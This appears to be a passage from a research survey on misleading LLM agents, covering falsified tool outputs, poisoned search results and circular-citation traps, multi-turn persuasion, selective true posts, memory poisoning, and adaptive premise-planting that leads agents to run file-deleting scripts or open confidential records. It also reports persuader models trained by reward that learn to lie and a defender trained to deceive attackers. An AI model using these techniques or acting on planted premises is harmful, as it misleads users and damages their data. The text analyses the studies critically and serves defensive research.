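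Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of detection inside the open model Gemma 3 12B, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Inverted risk scores changed the activity differently from randomly shuffled ones, and the researchers conclude that the model distinguishes the manipulation internally but doesn't act on it. The result doesn't show that Gemma recognised the inverted scores as false, because inverted and shuffled lists put different numbers next to each stock, and that difference alone would change the activity.

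### Repairs that left the advice unchanged

The later version of the study reports three failed repairs. In one, the researchers told the agent to check its own advice before giving it, but this didn't help because the agent checked against the same false data. In another, they changed the model's internal activations, which recovered less than 6% of the lost safety.

One check compared the tool data with the model's own knowledge from training. With a frontier model, it flagged the altered data in 99% to 100% of turns. The agent based its recommendations on the false figures despite these warnings, and its advice was no more suitable overall.

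Checking a tool's result can work if the agent has access to better evidence. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents small data-analysis tasks, such as finding the store with the highest revenue. They altered the result a tool returned but left the original table intact. With a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the success rate fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. When only one result was false, a second attempt often helped even without an instruction to verify, because the agent could then read clean data. When later results could also be false, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking them.

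Yang and colleagues had more success with instructions to verify, which reduced the use of false results from all three kinds of tool they tested and left accuracy with correct results largely unchanged. Many of their tasks were factual questions and calculations that the models could answer without a tool, whereas an investment adviser can't work out today's volatility without one. This may explain the difference.

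An operator could also have software, rather than the model, withhold the advice whenever the cross-check raises a flag, although this would be practical only if the check rarely flagged clean data. *Sell Me This Stock* recommends a suitability check against data that the agent cannot influence. For these ten stocks, a trusted list of risk scores would be enough. The software could compare each recommended stock's score with the investor's limit and reject any stock that exceeded it, whatever the agent had read. The comparison would have to be exact, because a tolerance of one point would let some unsuitable stocks through.

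### False search results and circular citations

An attacker can also falsify many sources at once so that they support each other. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a test harness called Potemkin, which sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. The attacker doesn't argue with the agent, as in conversational persuasion, or give it instructions.

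The researchers first asked agents to judge whether 150 claims were true, using search results that included false passages. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents got 8% of the verdicts wrong without an attack, 40% when one of the ten passages was false, 56% when three were, and 58% when five were. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of the search results.

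False passages were most effective in the plain, neutral style of a news agency, which led to wrong verdicts 55% of the time, compared with 42% for a formal, academic style and 37% for an informal one. An ordinary-looking passage probably gives the agent little reason to reject it.

Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious, as in "results suggest". This finding is less certain because it is based on only about ten errors with cautious wording and five with confident wording, across all five models.

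The other attack used false links instead of false facts. Agents researched scientific topics in a database of almost 10,000 real papers, to which the researchers had added invented papers that cited each other in a circle. An agent that followed these citations wasted some of its ten tool calls. Once in such a trap, most of the older models spent about 44% to 73% of their paper lookups on invented papers.

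Agents returned to invented papers two or more times in fewer than 1% of runs, although the paper describes the attack as a cause of infinite loops. More often, an agent followed a few false references and then stopped, or cited an invented paper as a genuine source.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet often said that it couldn't find the original paper on a topic, then relied on its own knowledge instead, which helped it leave the trap early. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes noted the same problem but kept following the invented references.

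### Resistance to one deception and the other

Zhan and colleagues later repeated both tests with five newer models. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong verdict when half the search results were false, and how often it entered a citation trap.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| **Older models** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
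| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| **Newer models** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama's low rate of entering traps is misleading because the model rarely used the tools. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8.

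The newer models were better at resisting false search results, but most still entered the traps. The clearest example is Qwen3.5, which was near the middle of the newer group for wrong verdicts but entered the trap in almost every run.

The table doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that resistance to one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other. Among the older models that used their tools, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Among the newer ones, Claude and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest rates on each test. There are too few models to conclude that resistance to one attack goes with resistance to the other.

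In the main text, the researchers claim only that the two kinds of resistance are independent. To support this, they trained a statistical model to predict when one attack would succeed, then tested it on the other attack. It scored 0.55 and 0.58 in the two directions, where 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the attacks succeed under different conditions, such as the style of a passage or the number of papers an agent opens. The test doesn't directly measure whether agents that resist one attack also resist the other. Even so, a developer who has tested an agent only with false search results has little basis to assume it will avoid false links.

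Zhan and colleagues also tried two simple defences. One filtered out text that a language model found statistically unusual, and the other told agents to examine tool results critically. Without a defence, the false search results succeeded in 41% of cases and the citation traps in about 49%. The filter reduced the success rate of the false search results to 22%, the instruction reduced it to 14%, and both reduced that of the citation traps to zero. But the agents began to reject genuine results. Without any attack, the share of tasks they completed fell from 83% to 48% with the filter and to 54% with the instruction.

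## Persuasion and selective evidence over a conversation

The investment advisers in the previous case changed their advice because a tool gave them false figures. An adversary who can't alter any tool can still argue with an agent or choose which true reports it reads. These methods are harder to study than false sensor readings because a language model's answers also change during ordinary work.

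### How ordinary reading changes a model's answers

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) measured this belief drift by asking models the same questions before and after a task. The questions came from surveys on 51 political subjects, such as gun control and abortion. In one task, the model read up to 80,000 words of political or historical writing. In another, it researched a similar topic on the web and wrote a report. The model was not asked to reconsider its views in either task.

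The researchers also gave the models small jobs in which the choice of tool implied a position. A model that had supported a ban on single-use plastics, for example, might have to choose between plastic and reusable utensils. The table shows how often the models' answers and choices changed.

| Model | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Choices, after reading | Choices, after research |
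|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

After the models read a text, their answers generally moved towards its politics. Doing research changed their answers less, probably because the research agent kept only short excerpts and summaries.

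A model's words and actions didn't always change together. After doing research, GPT-5 gave nearly the same answers but changed a tenth of its choices. These rates include any changes that would have occurred if the model had repeated the questions with no task in between. GPT-5's choices changed about equally often after both tasks, so much of that tenth may be random variation.

It is also unclear which part of a text causes the change. In a smaller test with ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, and just as many after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most related to each question. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. However, those 200 sentences alone also changed 90% of the answers, and the ten most relevant ones changed 77%. For Grok, either the related sentences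 or the rest of the text seems to have been enough, so a filter that removed only the relevant passages wouldn't have helped.

Drift of this kind makes an adversary's changes harder to notice, much as real currents hid the yacht's false drift. Suppose an operator regularly asks an agent 100 such questions, and ordinary reading changes about 13 of the answers. If the changes are independent, that number will often vary by three or four from one check to the next, so the operator would probably not notice an adversary who changed three more. Watching one important answer doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary reading changes it about one time in eight.

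An adversary's influence may be easier to notice when the target is a plain fact, because there may be little ordinary drift to hide it. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over five turns without an adversary. Confidence stayed close to 100% on factual and technical questions. Only Claude's overall confidence changed measurably, falling mainly because its confidence on open-ended questions dropped from about 87% to 78%. The study was small, with 15 comparisons per model.

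### True posts that suggest a false conclusion

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an adversary who uses only true statements. They took real social media posts about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The attackers tried to make another agent accept a rumour labelled false or unverified, using only posts labelled as true or as not being rumours.

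The attackers were language-model agents with separate jobs. One drafted a story from the true posts that favoured the rumour, and another split the story into short posts and ordered them. A third judged whether the result was persuasive and still true. Fake accounts then published these posts among ordinary ones, and an "analyst" agent read the feed and reported what had happened.

Fact-checking each post separately does not catch the deception because no single post contains the false claim. One post might truthfully report that a company director sold shares on Monday, and another that the company's factory closed on Friday. A reader may wrongly conclude that the director knew about the closure in advance.

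Repeating selected facts can mislead even a reader who weighs each one correctly. Suppose 30 true posts bear on an event. Of these, 18 fit the true explanation better and 12 fit a false one better, each by a factor of 1.5. A reader who starts with no preference and treats the posts as independent should arrive at odds of

$$1.5^{18-12} = 1.5^{6} \approx 11$$

to 1 in favour of the true explanation. Now suppose fake accounts repeat the 12 misleading posts in different words. If the reader counts the copies as new evidence, 24 posts favour the false explanation, and the odds become 11 to 1 in its favour. Every post is still true.

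Hu and colleagues tested 14 models as analysts. The eight proprietary models accepted the rumour in 74.4% of cases on average, and the six open-weight models in 70.6%. Rates ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, at 65.9%, was less susceptible than its smaller versions.

The main results don't show how often the analysts would have accepted the same rumours without an attack, so it is unclear how much the attack contributed to these rates. The closest comparison comes from the Charlie Hebdo posts, where the full team of attackers succeeded in 77.0% of cases and a single agent doing all the work succeeded in 26.8%. Removing the agent that arranged the order of the posts made a smaller difference, lowering the team's success rate to 69.7%.

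The deception may also have been less purely factual than the title suggests. The attackers rewrote the material, sometimes in deliberately vague wording, and relied on a language model to check that it remained true. Some of the target rumours were unverified, so accepting them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

According to Hu and colleagues, stronger reasoning makes a model more susceptible. They compared ordinary Qwen models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning version accepted the rumour in 79.2% of cases, compared with 67.1% for the ordinary version. At 14 billion, the rates were 76.8% and 71.9%. Asking two models to reason step by step raised their rates by 3 to 5 percentage points on one event. This may be because a model that searches more for connections between posts is more likely to infer false ones.

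The evidence for this comes only from small open-weight models, and their extra training may have changed more than their reasoning. Among the proprietary models, the more capable ones were generally less susceptible. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier findings that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

Five analysts examined each rumour, and then either a majority vote or an AI judge decided whether to accept their conclusion. Overall, these checks accepted the false conclusion more than 60% of the time. The AI judge, which could also read the original posts, did only slightly better than the vote. Voting reduces errors when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters make different mistakes. Here most analysts were wrong, and all had read the same feed. The analysts also gave the judge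 a confident explanation in place of scattered posts.

Hu and colleagues suggest several defences but test none of them. One is to trace each causal claim back to a post that supports it, which in the example would reveal that no post connects the share sale with the closure. Another is to watch for sudden jumps in an agent's belief, on the assumption that beliefs normally change gradually. An adversary might evade this check by releasing the posts slowly. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, the attack worked best with 11 to 15 posts, so the adversary would have enough posts to spread out.

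### How quickly models give in

An adversary can also argue for a false answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried this on six models with 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. Each conversation included up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers asked the original question outside the conversation, so that the check couldn't influence later turns. They measured the model's preference from the probability of the first word of its answer.

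The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, abandoned nearly all its correct answers, and 82.5% of the changes came after the first message. GPT-4o-mini resisted much better. The robustness score falls by one point for every 1% of answers that change from right to wrong. After four messages using the basic forms of persuasion, GPT-4o-mini scored 84 on general facts and 43 on medicine.

The study is less informative about how quickly the models in between changed their answers. It reports the average turn at which each model changed its answer, but some averages are above four even though there were only four persuasive messages. The averages therefore seem to include conversations in which the model never changed its answer, so they reflect both how quickly and how often each model changed.

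Asking a model to state its confidence lowered its average resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, although Huang and colleagues had expected that it might strengthen resistance, as it can in people. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by about 19 points on average, while Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B often improved. When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually declined over the preceding turns. This gradual decline might warn of a sudden change of answer, but asking for the model's confidence often lowers its resistance.

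Geng and colleagues found a different pattern in actions when they had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Depending on the technique, GPT-5 changed 61% to 73% of its stated answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 15% to 29%. In the tests of conversation length, most changes in stated answers appeared early, while the models' actions kept changing as the conversation continued. Claude changed its actions 37% to 44% of the time, more often than its answers, so an operator who only asked for its opinion would have missed much of the effect.

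None of these experiments reproduces a walk-off, because the persuader argues for the same position throughout. A change in the fourth turn is therefore a delayed response to constant pressure. A closer equivalent to the yacht attack would start with a claim the model already accepts and alter it slightly each turn.

The experiments also don't fully separate the effect of a long conversation from that of a single well-chosen message. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) describes a design that could help, in which the attacker has a record of every earlier attempt but the target has no memory of them, so each message has to work alone. If the same messages were much more effective in one continuous conversation, this would show that their effects build up.

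On this evidence, an adversary gains little by spreading persuasion over many messages if the first one already persuades the model. A gradual approach might be worthwhile against more resistant models, especially if the adversary wants to change what an agent does.

### Persuaders that learn from their targets

Developers can train a model to persuade by rewarding it for changing a listener's mind. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) did this with two small Qwen3 models and found that they learned to lie. In training against a stubborn listener, the average shift in the listener's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. On one test set, the number of invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six.

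A more resistant listener led the persuader to lie more often. After 100 training steps, the persuader used false information in nearly every conversation with a stubborn listener, compared with 73% of those with a neutral one. Checking individual claims should catch many of these falsehoods, but it doesn't help against selected true posts.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) gives the persuader more detailed feedback. During training, a separate probe measures the listener's belief throughout the conversation, as it advances or falls back between turns, so the persuader earns a reward for progress as well as for the final result. This method worked better than rewarding only the outcome, and it also worked on listener models not used in training. The persuader learned to find out what the listener thought before arguing, much as the attack on driverless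 cars tested for a weak moment before increasing the false shift.

An adversary inside a group of cooperating agents can also plan ahead. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) describes an insider that drafts several messages, predicts how the other agents would answer after reading each, and sends the most promising one. The simulated radar jammer planned its pull similarly, by testing it on a copy of the tracker.

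The proposed defence trains the other agents to prefer the answers they gave when no attacker was present. Those answers may be wrong, though, and a debate is useful only if the participants can change their minds.

### Resisting persuasion and accepting corrections

The same concern applies to the defences that Huang and colleagues tested. They compared an instruction to maintain correct answers with extra training on conversations in which each model had given in. The table shows the robustness scores, where 100 means the model never changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

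| Model | No defence | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Training made GPT-4o-mini almost immune to persuasion but barely helped the Llama models. Part of the difference may come from the training method, because GPT-4o-mini was trained through OpenAI's service and the Llama models with a technique that adjusts fewer parameters. Every message in these tests argued for a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored 100.

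*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested how GPT-4o responds to misleading and correct arguments. The model initially got 56% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions right. It abandoned 51% of its correct answers after three turns of misleading arguments, and replaced 85% of its wrong answers after three turns of correct ones. GPT-4o could therefore distinguish good arguments from bad ones, but only to some extent.

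Whether a change of answer is justified depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as an ideal standard for this. It multiplies the odds before the new evidence by the strength of that evidence:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of this evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of this evidence if the claim is false}}$$

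Suppose a model must choose between two answers and assigns the first a probability of 80%, so the odds are 4 to 1 against the second. A source that is right 90% of the time then supports the second answer. That evidence is nine times as likely if the second answer is true, so the odds become 9 to 4 in its favour and the model should switch. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the first answer is still about 73% likely and the model should keep it. In a real conversation, a model rarely has a reliable estimate of its own accuracy or the source's.

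Shapira and colleagues tested how Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra respond to such evidence. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was only the user's opinion. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record.

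Shapira and colleagues conclude that models defer to users, a tendency called sycophancy, because they treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. The tested models deferred about as often when they were told that only an independent grader would see the answer, which counts against the common explanation that models defer to win approval.

A model that resists users may also resist good evidence. In a test where half of the claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a credible source's claim 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Within a single model, instructions not to defer to the user reduced both gullibility and willingness to accept reliable corrections.

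Deferring to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small open-weight models, the researchers removed 1,000 of the billions of weights, chosen because they supported deference to users. The models then deferred less and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer reliable corrections.

Better training may make it possible to separate the two. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's belief changes with those that Bayes' rule would require, instead of treating every change as a failure. Rewarding models for updates closer to the rule reduced both sycophancy and errors in updating.

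Even a model that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would believe a false price from a feed that had been accurate for months, so better judgement of arguments can't replace an independent check of the price.

### A defender that misleads its attacker

A model can also use gradual deception to protect information. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a defender to mislead an attacker who asks for private details. In one example, the attacker knows that an employee called Diana works in the Operations division, and the attacker wants to find out her department and team.

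If the defender refuses to answer, the attacker knows that the defender has recognised the attack, and may try another approach. If the defender names a team from another division, the attacker notices the lie. A successful lie has to fit what the attacker already knows, for example by placing Diana in a different department within Operations. The defender isn't told what the attacker knows, so it has to infer this from the attacker's questions.

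In the experiments, Gemini 3 Flash played the attacker and kept a score of how much it trusted the defender. It ended the conversation if its trust ran out or if it believed it had the answer. The defender succeeded only if the attacker ended the conversation convinced of a false answer, without learning any new true information.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a defender, with one reward for fooling the attacker and another for correctly estimating what the attacker initially knew. In the harder cases, where the attacker had some knowledge, its success rate rose from 13.2% to 42.4%. Given instructions but no special training, Gemini 3 Pro reached 34.4% and GPT-5.4 reached 26.7%. When the researchers also counted cases where the attacker knew nothing, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the trained defender, at 57.8% compared with 51.3%.

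Success depended mostly on understanding the attacker. A defender rewarded only for estimating the attacker's knowledge succeeded in 40.6% of the harder cases, compared with 34.4% for one rewarded only for successful deception.

The trained defender did worse against attackers that weren't used in its training. Its success rate fell to 31.2% against one that asked the same question in several ways, and to 34.4% against one that pretended to know more than it did. Gemini 3 Pro's rates against the same attackers were 35.4% and 20.8%.

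These scores don't show that misleading an attacker protects information better than refusing to answer. Refusing can keep the secret, but a defender that always refused scored close to zero because it never fooled the attacker. Xiao and colleagues also assumed that everyone who asked was an attacker, but in practice the defender might give false information to an honest user. They take no position on whether models should mislead anyone, and they acknowledge that others could use the same training to build a better attacker.

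## False premises planted in an agent's memory and surroundings

A persuader's influence on a language model usually ends with the conversation, because the model starts the next one with an empty context. But an agent with persistent memory may save a false statement and read it again weeks later, when the email or web page it came from is no longer in its context.

### How a false statement becomes the agent's own knowledge

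Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an office assistant that receives an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and saves the new address. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the adversary.

According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), an attack like this succeeds only if the agent stores the false information, retrieves it for a later task, and then acts on it instead of ignoring it or preferring other evidence. An agent that reads fresh data at every turn depends less on its notes, which may be why altered memory alone barely changed the investment advice.

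When an agent stores information, it often loses the record of where that information came from. Memory software commonly summarises what it saves, so "an outside email says the address has changed" can become "this is the colleague's address". The agent may then suspect a genuine message that the colleague sends from the old address. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from, and that agents treat what they retrieve as trusted knowledge.

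Unlike an error in a Kalman filter, a stored note doesn't fade by itself, so a single false message can be enough.

Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model. The agent encountered the planted material during an ordinary task, and the user made a related request in a later session. The last column of the table is the product of the two rates before it.

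| Planted material | Agent | Agent stored it | Agent acted on it, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible false fact | OpenClaw | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| | HERMES | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past task | OpenClaw | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| | HERMES | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Claim repeated many times | OpenClaw | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| | HERMES | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |

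The large difference between the agents comes from the software around the model. HERMES has looser rules about what to save and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Repeating a claim works well because both agents compress long histories into notes, and the model treats repeated claims as important.

Torres and colleagues tested five other memory designs with four models and found higher rates. The agents stored about 98% of the planted messages and acted on about 60%. Most of these designs save nearly everything the agent receives.

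### What happens to it over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted text through five memory systems, over sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. The text was meant to make the agent take a particular action, for example by misrepresenting what the user wanted, so it was closer to prompt injection than a plain false fact is.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, four of the five systems stored the text at least 97% of the time, but it influenced only 8% to 21% of later tasks, in large part because the systems often failed to retrieve it. One system, Graphiti, retrieved the text for only a third of later tasks because its searches return short extracted facts instead of the full record. When the researchers used another model to tailor the text to each memory system, it influenced 9% to 46% of later tasks.

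The planted material can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a false note records what it did, and the new record repeats the premise. In A-MEM, a system of linked notes, 40% of the retrievals that returned planted material included one of these later records, and 63% did after the tailoring. Several notes then seem to confirm each other, although they all come from one message. The traffic detector that retrained on junk it had let through had a similar problem.

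A false memory has less influence when the agent also has many genuine ones. When the researchers first gave each agent a history of about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text influenced at most about 5% of later tasks. In the Letta system, agents retrieved the text in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and it no longer influenced any of them. A newly installed agent may therefore be easier to mislead than one with months of notes. Even with the added history, the attack influenced at least one later task in 45% of the sequences that used the Memora system.

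### Premises that support later premises

An adversary can also plant false statements in the files and web pages that an agent reads while it works, and make each one support the next. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in computer-using agents, which operate a person's files, email and browser. In an early test, an agent refused to run a script that deleted files, because the script was dangerous and unrelated to the user's task. The agent ran it after the researchers added a false error to a log and described the script in a project document as the fix for that error.

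Conartist automates the process. It plants a plausible factual statement where the agent is likely to read it, then monitors what the agent does. If the agent seems to accept the statement, the program adds another that relies on it. If the agent objects, the program changes the statement or moves it. It also keeps a list of the premises it has planted but not yet used, for later steps to build on.

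The main test combined 80 ordinary user tasks, such as handling email or booking travel, with 30 harmful goals to make 576 cases. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful action took place in the simulated environment. Each method had up to three attempts per case.

| Method | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
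| Fixed sequence of steps | 3.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Best earlier adaptive attack | 17.7% | 11.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Conartist | 32.1% | 22.9% | 21.4% | 17.2% |

The single instruction stated the harmful goal openly, so its failure doesn't show how well one carefully disguised message would work. The fixed sequences were also spread over several steps but rarely succeeded, which suggests that dividing an attack into steps helps little unless the steps adapt to the agent. When the researchers removed the part of Conartist that adapts its premises, success against Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 32.1% to 1.9%.

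A real attacker would probably do much worse than these figures suggest. In the main test, Conartist could see the agent's actions and its reasons for refusing. An outsider usually can't watch someone else's agent at work, whereas an attacker following a driverless car can see it drift. When Conartist's successful strategies were reused without this feedback, they succeeded in 3.7% of cases when the user's task had a different goal from the one used in development, and in 2.8% when the tasks were assigned at random.

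The agents often became suspicious and investigated, but 144 of the 185 successful attacks on Qwen3.5-Plus got past such a check. In some cases the agent looked for confirmation and found forged evidence that the adversary had also planted. In others the agent caused the harm by investigating. One agent, for example, opened confidential records to verify a claim and only afterwards recognised the deception. Qwen3.5-Plus still completed the user's own task in 87% of cases, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

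Rong and colleagues also tested 24 attacks on an agent that used a copy of Reddit through its graphical interface. Conartist succeeded in 16, compared with 9 for the best earlier method. It succeeded in only 4 against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The provider's safety filter refused suspicious screenshots, but the agent also completed only 42% of legitimate tasks.

### One message compared with an extended attack

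*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) compared a one-shot attack with an extended one. Its benchmark has 644 cases covering five kinds of long attack. Two assume a malicious user, who either talks the agent into a harmful task over several messages (intent hijacking) or divides the task into steps that look harmless (tool chaining).

The other three assume an adversary who controls some of what the agent reads. Task injection leads the agent from the user's task to a harmful one through plausible intermediate steps. Memory poisoning plants false user preferences or justifications, so that the agent later accepts a request it would normally refuse. Objective drifting gradually changes the agent's goal.

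Objective drifting resembles a walk-off, but it changes the agent's goal more than its world model. In one example, product descriptions gradually lead a shopping agent to favour a brand, although its user wanted the lowest price. The agent may still have every price right. This attack succeeded against Claude 4.5 in 5% of cases and against Qwen-3 in 92%.

The one-shot comparison covers only task injection. The table also gives the results for memory poisoning.

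| Model | Task injection, one message | Task injection, extended | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 41.0% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 38.8% |

The extended attack did better than the single message against five of the six models, though only barely against Gemini 3. The difference reflects more than the number of turns, because the single message was a standard text that told the agent to put the harmful task first, while the extended attack disguised its aim and rewrote its text in response to the agent.

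Resisting injected tasks gave little protection against false memories. Claude 4.5 never carried out an injected task, but memory poisoning succeeded against it in 39% of cases.

The defences showed a similar gap. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions in incoming data reduced the success rate of task injection against Qwen-3 from 93% to 7%, but that of memory poisoning only from 48% to 41%, probably because a false preference doesn't look enough like an instruction. Dash and colleagues also found this weakness. The best of their four detectors caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or triggers, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content.

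Repeating the user's request at every step, which is meant to keep the agent on its task, reduced the success rate of memory poisoning (planting false memories) from 39% to 8% for Claude 4.5, but only from 63% to 57% for GPT-4o.

### Overwriting a profile or reshaping memory

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a sudden and a gradual way of planting the same belief. They first had 64 simulated agents, split into two groups, divide points between pairs of recipients by choosing one of 13 options. In one version of the task, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while option 3 gave the agent's own group 16 and the other group 8.

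When both groups were agents, they favoured their own group, and their choices averaged 4.2. When the researchers told them the other group was human, the average was 6.7, close to an equal split. The attack therefore tried to convince the agents that no real people were taking part.

The sudden method added this claim to the agent's profile, the fixed description of itself and its situation that it consults for every decision. The gradual method used the agent's memory. The agent wrote a short reflection after each decision, and the attack added a sentence that cast doubt on whether a human was present. These sentences accumulated in the notes that the agent reread before later decisions. The researchers had selected and reworded them based on how much they lowered the agent's estimate of how likely it was that a real person was involved.

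The profile change lowered the average choice only from 6.7 to 6.4. Its effect appeared early and then faded, possibly because the agents went back to treating the other group as human. The memory attack lowered the average to 3.1, roughly a 16-to-8 split, and the effect lasted until the end. Using both methods together lowered the average to 2.9.

The memory attack repeated its claim after every decision and placed it among the agent's own recent thoughts. Either could explain its greater effect, so the experiments don't cleanly compare slow and sudden deception. The attacker also needed direct access to the profile and memory, and the experiments used one small model, GPT-4o mini. The human recipients were simulated, so the planted belief was true.

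Wang and colleagues then added a gate that checked text before the agent saved it. If the text made an unverified claim about who was human, the gate replaced the claim with a note that the agent couldn't verify it. With the gate in place, the average choice under both attacks together returned to 7.0. But the researchers built the gate for this particular claim and didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

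### Persuasion before an unrelated task

An adversary might also change an agent's opinion on one subject to try to affect its work on another. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had an agent discuss a controversial subject, such as climate engineering, before an unrelated web research or coding task. For comparison, some runs began with a neutral conversation and others with none.

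| | Persuasion first | Neutral conversation first | No conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, average time | 96 s | 61 s | 83 s |
| Websites visited | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Coding, average time | 25 s | 51 s | 21 s |

The researchers conclude that persuasion affects later work, because web research took 56% longer after persuasion than after a neutral conversation, and coding took about half as long. But the persuaded agents behaved much like agents that had had no conversation, so the neutral conversation may account for most of the difference. Web activity also increased when the agent had kept its original opinion, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a change of belief.

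A separate test gives better evidence that a stated belief can affect an agent's behaviour. Instead of persuading the agent, the researchers told it just before the task what it believed. Agents told that they accepted a claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told that they rejected it. Most of these experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. They measured how much work the agents did, so they don't show that an adversary could use an unrelated opinion to steer an agent towards a chosen false conclusion.

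### Attacks on products in use

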